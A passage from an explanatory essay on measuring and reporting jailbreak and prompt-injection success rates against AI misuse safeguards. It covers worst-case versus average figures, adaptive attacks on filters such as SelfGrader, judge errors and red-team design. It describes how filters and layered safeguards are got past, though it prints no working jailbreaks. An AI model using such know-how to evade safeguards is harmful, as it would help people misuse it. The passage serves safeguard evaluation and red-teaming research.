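The highest measured success rate can even overstate how well that attack works on the requests tested. If 50 attacks each have a true success rate of 10%, and testers run each one once on 100 requests, the best will probably score around 17% by luck alone. Testers can correct for this by running the best-scoring attack again on new requests, as CAISI did when it measured its red teamers' attacks on tasks it had held back.

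The margin of error on an average usually covers only the choice of prompts, so it understates the uncertainty. The MLCommons benchmark has 24 requests for each category of harm. If a model refused all 24, its true failure rate in that category could still be as high as 12%. The judge also makes mistakes. On a set of answers that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it wrongly flagged safe answers that often on the benchmark, the reported rate could not be below 37.9%, but it is 18.65%. The judge's error rate must therefore be quite different on the benchmark's own answers.

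Maple, Yucel and colleagues decided not to publish results for each model in each category until they can give margins of error that account for the judge's mistakes.

Averages can also help estimate exposure to casual misuse, which Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors can partly stop. FAR.AI uses its fixed set to test for this protection. Timm and colleagues define a minimal standard that requires developers to protect reasonably against a designated set of easily available jailbreaks, and they find that several leading models miss it. Gleave says in the podcast that any model should be able to pass the test, which was never meant to be the hardest possible. A model that fails it has a serious problem, regardless of how it performs against stronger attackers.

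But casual attackers may become better prepared over time. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and explosives. An estimate based on people who try one old prompt and give up would not account for a group like that.

### One catastrophe or many small harms

Which figure matters more depends on how the harm from misuse adds up. For some misuse, such as fraudulent emails, the total harm grows roughly with the number of successes:

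expected successes = number of attempts × average success rate

Cutting the average attack success rate from 2% to 1% prevents about 10,000 successes per million attempts, which is a large benefit even if one expert still gets through every time. The average is a suitable measure here if the tested attacks resemble those people actually use and each success does about the same damage.

For other misuse, one success could be catastrophic. If attacker i has a chance q(i) of getting the help they need, the chance that at least one of n independent attackers gets it is

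1 − (1 − q(1)) × (1 − q(2)) × … × (1 − q(n))

Suppose 1,000 people try to get a model to help with a biological weapon. Of these, 999 copy public jailbreaks and have a 0.01% chance each, and the last is an expert with a 90% chance. The average chance is only 0.1%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 91%. Blocking every public jailbreak would lower that to 90%, while stopping the expert would lower it to about 10%. In this case, the worst-case figure and the effort the expert needed are much more useful than the average. Reporting that effort also makes it matter less if, as critics object, worst-case results are near 100% for every system.

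An attacker who gets an answer may still need materials, equipment and skill to cause a catastrophe. Maple, Yucel and colleagues consider this when they decide what to publish. For each category, they ask how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, whether the information has lawful uses, whether attackers mainly lack information or materials, and how sophisticated attackers are likely to be. These questions would also help a developer choose whether to put the worst-case or average figure first. For weapons of mass harm, the worst-case figure should come first because the outcomes could be catastrophic and hard to contain, and because specialised knowledge is a large part of what attackers lack.

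Some kinds of misuse need both figures:

| Misuse | How the harm adds up | Figure that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent messages | With the number of successes | Average over realistic attempts |
| Help with a biological weapon | One success may be enough | Strongest attacker's success, with the effort needed |
| Ransomware | With the number of successes, but one shared jailbreak can serve many criminals | Both |
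| Hijacking one person's AI agent | One success may empty an account | Chance of at least one success in repeated attempts |

An average seems appropriate for ransomware because each attack harms a limited number of victims, but the average rises sharply if someone sells a universal jailbreak that many criminals can use at once. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that malicious researchers may sell jailbreaks on a black market if companies offer no legitimate, well-paid way to report them.

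For prompt injection, the right figure depends on who will use it. An average helps a company that runs agents for a million customers estimate how many will lose money, but a single customer who is attacked repeatedly cares whether any attempt works. For Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 4.7% for one attempt and 63.0% for a hundred. If every attempt in every scenario had the same independent 4.7% chance, the second figure would have been about 99%, so some scenarios were much harder to break than others. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* concludes that such a defense "reduces incidents; it does not bound them".

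A single average can also mix the two kinds of harm. The 18.65% from MLCommons weights 11 categories equally, including defamation, copyright and weapons. Attacks raised the share of unsafe answers about weapons from 3.65% to 17.85%, while the share for sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. A developer could lower the overall figure by improving only the categories where a single failure does little damage.

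## What must a report state before its figure can be read as a worst case?

When misuse could be catastrophic, the worst-case figure should come first. But any measured worst case is a lower bound on what the best attacker could do, so a low figure may come from a strong safeguard or a weak search. Readers can judge which is more likely only if they know how the testers searched, and developers must explain this in more detail when the figure is lower.

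Even an informed attacker's search can greatly underestimate the worst case. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on small open models with attackers who knew each defense. One attack was a genetic search, which breeds new prompts from its best earlier ones. It succeeded on 74% of attempts against the undefended model and 3% when a guard model, a language model trained to flag harmful requests and answers, was in place. A second attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, succeeded far less often overall and had about a thirtieth of the search budget, yet 19% of its attempts got past the guard model. The 3% figure was correctly measured with an informed attacker and the larger budget, but it was at least six times too low as a worst case.

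### Describing the attacker

These are the facts a reader needs about the test:

| Item | What to state | Possible mistake if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Which safeguards were on, and whether attackers faced them all at once | Treating a result for one layer as a result for the product |
| Knowledge | What attackers knew about the design of the safeguards | Mistaking secrecy for robustness |
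| Access and feedback | Whether attackers saw the model's internals, its scores, or only its answers, and whether they learned which layer refused | Assuming that an ordinary customer could do the same |
| Budget | Tries per request, hours, money and computing power | Comparing a long search with a short one |
| Who searched | A program, people or both, with their experience and pay | Assuming that a program finds everything people would |
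| Fit | Whether the testers designed the attack for this defense, and which part of it they targeted | Reading a general-purpose attack as a tailored one |
| Stopping point | When and why testing ended, and whether attackers were still making progress | Mistaking an interrupted search for one that had run out of ideas |

The target matters because developers can't safely calculate the strength of combined safeguards from separate tests of each one. If two filters each let through 10% of attacks, together they let through 1% only if their failures are unrelated. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared such calculations with direct attacks on the assembled safeguards. Wherever the data were precise enough to compare, the calculated attack success rate was lower than the measured one.

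A report should state the number of separate runs along with the budget, because a search that involves chance can succeed on different requests each time. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the same attack on the same undefended model, the sets of requests it succeeded on had an average correlation of only 0.62, where 1 would mean identical sets. A single run would therefore have missed some vulnerable requests.

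For human red teamers, motivation matters as much as skill. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could set up a red team whose results are unlikely to overstate how robust the safeguards are. The developer hires contractors for their record of getting past safeguards and pays them a wage plus a bonus for success. The contractors own no shares in the company, because a shareholder might want the model to pass. The developer also replaces contractors who do much worse than the rest, in case they are bored or not trying.

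The red teamers should have at least the information and resources of real attackers, including a cash budget and access to published or sold jailbreaks. They may word a request in any way, attempt the requests in any order, and learn how complete each answer is. Real attackers usually have less freedom and feedback, so the result should overstate how easily they would succeed. That bias is reasonable in a worst-case test if it is disclosed in the report.

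### What "adaptive" can mean

Many papers now call some of their attacks adaptive, but the word covers very different tests. It can mean that the attack revises its prompts based on the model's answers, as many general-purpose jailbreak programs do, or that someone studied the defense and built an attack for it.

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports both worst-case and average-case figures. SelfGrader is a filter that checks each request before the main model answers. It asks a language model to rate separately how malicious and how harmless the request is, each from 0 to 100. It combines the two ratings into one score, using the probabilities the model gives to the different numbers, and blocks the request if the score is above 50.

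Their first adaptive test used three published programs against Llama 3 8B, a small open model:

| Attack program | ASR without a filter | ASR with SelfGrader |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 14% | 6% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 49% | 2% |
| X-Teaming | 91% | 0% |
| Mean | 51.3% | 2.7% |

SelfGrader clearly helps against these programs. But their designers didn't build them to defeat a filter that rates requests with numbers, and the budgets were modest, with at most 200 queries per target for LLM-Fuzzer and five rounds for TAP. It is also unclear whether the programs used feedback from the filter. Zhang and colleagues write in one place that the programs responded to both the main model and the filter, but in another they mention only the main model.

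In their second adaptive test, Zhang and colleagues did aim at the filter. A program searched at random for a string of text that would make the filter's language model answer "0", and they attached the string to jailbreak prompts collected from the internet. The ASR was 0%. However, 0 means "safe" when the question is how malicious the request is, and "dangerous" when the question is how harmless it is. If the string made the model answer 0 to both questions, the combined score would be

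0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 − 0) = 50

which is exactly the blocking threshold. So the search pursued a goal that could bring a request only to the edge of being allowed. Zhang and colleagues themselves explain that a string favouring one number may not shift the overall score.

The same search barely helped against two other filters. ASR against Llama Guard was 5.7% with the added string and 6.1% without it, and ASR against SelfDefend was 2.3% and 2.1%. If an attack adds nothing against weaker filters, its failure against a stronger one can't be good evidence that the stronger one is robust. Testers can avoid this problem by first showing that their attack works on something, such as the same filter with one part switched off.

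SelfGrader's "0% under adaptive attack" should read "0% under a search that targeted one of the numbers the filter uses". The result does not show that SelfGrader is weak, since an attack on the combined score might also fail. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that future attackers may target the rating prompt or the number probabilities.

### What zero successes show

If n independent attempts all fail, the largest success rate p that would still produce that result at least 5% of the time is

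p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. The approximation works well unless n is small:

| Attempts without a success | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A report of no successes in 1,000 attempts should add that the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a product that received a million similar attempts would give harmful help about 3,000 times, and testers who ran another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

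The attempts must also be independent. If testers send 100 requests ten times each and the model gives nearly the same answer to every repeat, they learn little more than they would from 100 attempts, and the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.3%.

A further condition is that future attacks come from the same source as the tested ones. Zhang and colleagues drew their 1,000 prompts at random from a larger public collection, so their 0% result supports an upper bound of about 0.3% for that collection when that kind of string is added to the prompts. It provides no bound for a different attack, however many prompts they test.

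This also limits what a failed search proves. Each query in an adaptive search builds on earlier ones, so the queries aren't independent and the whole search counts as one trial. If ten separate searches against a safeguard all fail, the next one could still have a 26% chance of success. That bound is the same whether each search used 100 queries or 10,000. A failure is more impressive with a larger budget, but readers can only take that into account if the report states the budget.

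### Errors that a stronger attack won't fix

A report can describe a strong attacker in full and still give the wrong attack success rate if the judge miscounts. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model as the judge, and it refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. Many testing programs would record those as failed attacks. But the ungraded answers were about as long as the others, and none was a refusal by the model under test. A second judge from another developer graded all 240 and counted 167 as successful attacks.

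Counting the judge's refusals as failed attacks would have understated the attack success rate (ASR) by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defense that let many attacks through. The undefended model's ASR would have been 66% instead of 74%. The guard model's 3% wouldn't have changed, because the guard blocked nearly everything before the judge saw an answer. So the error makes weak safeguards look better without changing the figures for strong ones. The error would grow with more successful attacks, which produce more of the content that a judge may refuse to read.

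Alotaibi and Ahmed account for ungraded answers by giving a range. For the undefended model it runs from 66%, if every ungraded answer counts as a failure, to 75%, if every one counts as a success. A report can do the same with little extra work.

The grading wasn't fully reliable either. A judge that graded the same answer twice changed its verdict in 4.7% of cases. One of the researchers also labelled 618 answers, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the automatic verdicts, and counted 494 successes where the automatic judges counted 402. Using the human labels raised the attack success rate by up to 6 percentage points, depending on the safeguard. That barely affects the gap between 3% and 74%, but it could easily change the order of safeguards with similar scores.

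Another error concerns who deserves credit for a refusal. A filter and the model behind it can both refuse, and a low ASR for the pair may be mostly the model's work. *0%, 45%, or 99%* describes a simple way to separate them. When the filter blocks a request, the user receives a fixed message and the model never answers, so testers can count the filter's blocks by searching the stored answers for that exact message. They then count the model's own refusals among the rest:

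filter's share of refusals = filter's blocks / (filter's blocks + model's refusals)

The researchers tested one text filter in three ways, with 100 harmful prompts each time:

| What the filter could read | Filter's blocks | Filter's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Only a harmless placeholder, because the harmful request was in an image | 0 | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 41–45% |
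| The original request, before the attacker disguised it | 98 | 99% |

The case in the last row can't happen in a real product, because an attacker doesn't supply the undisguised version of a request. It happens in tests because the software often stores only one version of each request and passes it to every part of the defense. Correcting this mistake for another defense cut the largest measured benefit from 63 percentage points to 3, which was no longer statistically significant. The researchers found the same flaw in the design of several published testing programs, so careful testers can inherit it without noticing.

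The first row shows why a buyer should care. In front of one model, an image-reading filter blocked 99 of 100 requests and a text-only filter blocked none. The two still looked almost equally good, with 100 and 91 refusals, because the model itself refused most of the requests that got through. In front of Pixtral 12B, which answers many of these requests without a filter, the image filter cut the ASR from 60% to 2%, while two text-only filters left it at 59% and 61%.

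To measure how much harm a filter prevents, testers have to run the same attacks with the filter switched off. The filter's share of refusals doesn't measure this, because the model might have refused the blocked requests anyway.

### What the UK AI Security Institute asks for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published in February 2025 with a template for developers, sets out five steps. In the institute's summary, developers should state what their safeguards must prevent, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. In the first step, developers should also name the attackers they have in mind and state any assumptions about them. Without this information, readers cannot tell which attacks a worst-case figure has to cover.

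Static tests can contribute to the third step, where AISI lists tests on existing datasets as one kind of evidence, alongside red teaming and automated attacks. AISI does not list static results as sufficient on their own, and it recommends that outsiders either gather the evidence or assess it. Static tests also suit the regular reassessments in the fourth step because they are quick to repeat.

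In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025), the AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that developers could make transparent decisions about releasing a model if they set thresholds for measured safeguard performance. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, show how this might work in an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

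A hypothetical developer starts with a fixed list of harmful requests that experts chose to represent the steps towards some large-scale harm. Red teamers try to get each request answered by any method, and the developer records how many requests each red teamer has completed after each hour of work. The result is a curve for each person rather than one percentage.

Account bans would interrupt the red teamers' search, so the developer doesn't enforce them during this test. The red teamers are told when they would have lost an account, and the developer adds the hours needed to get a new one to the total, using a separate team's measurements. Most ASR tests ignore account bans.

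The developer then estimates what the delay does to real attackers. Suppose someone needs answers to r requests and would make Q requests a day if the model had no safeguards. Let E(r) be the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for those r requests. The chance p of causing the harm is then related to the time spent by

p with safeguards, after r/Q + E(r) days = p without safeguards, after r/Q days

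For example, someone who needs 60 answers at three a day would get them in 20 days from an unprotected model. If the safeguards cost another 40 days, that person has the same chance of success after 60 days as he or she would have had after 20. Many people would give up before then. The developer estimates how many by asking experts how long such attackers typically persist, and calculates the risk as

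risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The relevant figure is the difference between this risk and the risk if the model didn't exist. If the difference exceeds the developer's threshold, the developer doesn't release the model.

The testing continues after release, because many more people will then be looking for jailbreaks. The developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk approaches the threshold. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing, and with their example numbers the risk took three months to cross the threshold. A month would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause within days, and they leave such cases as an open problem.

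They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It also covers only novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so a safety case built on it wouldn't apply to an expert or a well-funded group. That restriction is a strength if the developer states it, because readers then know which worst case the figure describes. The larger weakness is that experts must guess how many people would attempt the harm and how long they would persist. A developer who distrusts those guesses can still publish the red teamers' curves, which don't depend on them.

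### Rewriting "blocks 99% of jailbreaks"

Imagine a developer who announces that a new filter "blocks 99% of jailbreaks". The claim rests on a test of 20 public jailbreaks, each tried once on the same 200 harmful requests. Of the 4,000 attempts, 40 succeeded. Here is what the developer could report instead, with invented results throughout:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Static mean | 1% of attempts succeeded (40 of 4,000), or 1.5% if the 20 answers that the judge refused to grade were all successes |
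| Strongest attack on the list | Succeeded on 7% of requests (14 of 200) |
| Union coverage | 13% of requests (26 of 200) |
| Same attacks with the filter off | 3% of attempts succeeded |
| Attackers in the adaptive test | Four experienced red teamers, working separately, paid for each success |
| Knowledge and access | Knew how the filter worked, saw which layer had refused, and had no access to the model's internals |
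| Fit | Designed new attacks for this model and filter together, using 150 of the requests |
| Best new attack, on the other 50 requests | 10% after 2 hours of work per person, 34% after 10 hours, 82% after 40 hours |
| Account bans | The red teamer with the best attack would have lost three accounts, at about 6 hours each |
| Stopping point | The budget ran out while the success rate was still rising |
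| Harmless requests refused | 2% of 1,000 |

The developer could then write this summary:

The model and filter together stopped 99% of attempts with 20 public jailbreaks, compared with 97% for the model alone. For 13% of the harmful requests, at least one of those jailbreaks worked. An experienced red teamer who knew the design found an attack that worked on 82% of new requests after 40 hours, or about 58 including time lost to bans. Longer testing would probably have found stronger attacks.

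The summary still includes the 99%, which is useful to readers who want to know about copied jailbreaks. It now also shows that the filter itself cut successful attempts from 3% to 1%. For readers worried about determined attackers, it estimates how much work such an attacker would need. The 82% is still a lower bound, and the 58 hours are one person's result, which a luckier or better attacker could beat.

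The wording would need just as much care if the red teamers had found nothing. The developer could then report that four experienced people, each with 40 hours and full knowledge of the design, failed to find an attack that worked on most requests. Four failed searches leave an upper bound of 53% on the chance that the next equally skilled person would succeed:

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%

A report could accurately describe this test as "no universal jailbreak found in 160 hours of expert testing," but a test by four people can't establish that the safeguard "resists expert attackers."
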